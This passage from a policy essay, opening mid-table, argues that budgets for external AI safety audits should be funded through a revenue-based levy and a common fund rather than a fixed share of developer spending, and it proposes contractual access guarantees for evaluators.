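| 0.1% | $84 million | $100,000 |
| 1% | $836 million | $1 million |

It would take 0.01% of OpenAI's spending to match METR's reported budget for 2025. A share of 0.1% would pay for more than 300 evaluators at $250,000 each, several times as many as METR and Apollo could hire and train in a year.

For the small developer, 0.1% wouldn't cover one serious test. Searching for an agent failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks costs $300,000 at ten dollars a task, regardless of who built the model. A small company with a dangerous biology model needs a thorough audit, while a very large company may spend most of its money serving customers a model that auditors already know well.

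Some of an auditor's needs do grow with the developer. A company that runs more agents produces more transcripts to search, and one that trains more models has more checkpoints to sample. A ratio makes the most sense for these needs, but total spending is a poor base for it. An auditor monitoring internal agents needs tokens in proportion to what those agents write, and one repeating the company's safety tests needs a fraction of what the company used for them. Outsiders would have to verify these quantities, and Anthropic's decision to drop METR's check on its compute shows how hard that may be. Companies would also have a reason to relabel their costs.

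It would be better to separate raising the money from spending it. A levy based on developers' revenue or total spending, which accountants already check, could pay into a common fund. The body running the fund could then pay for each audit according to its purpose, with a minimum that doesn't depend on company size. Developers would still have to give auditors access to unreleased models, with enough throughput to use them, as a condition of operating. No country has such a system, and passing the necessary law could take years. In the meantime, developers could write a token budget, a minimum rate limit and a fixed period of access into their contracts with evaluators, and promise not to cut any of them because of what the evaluators find.
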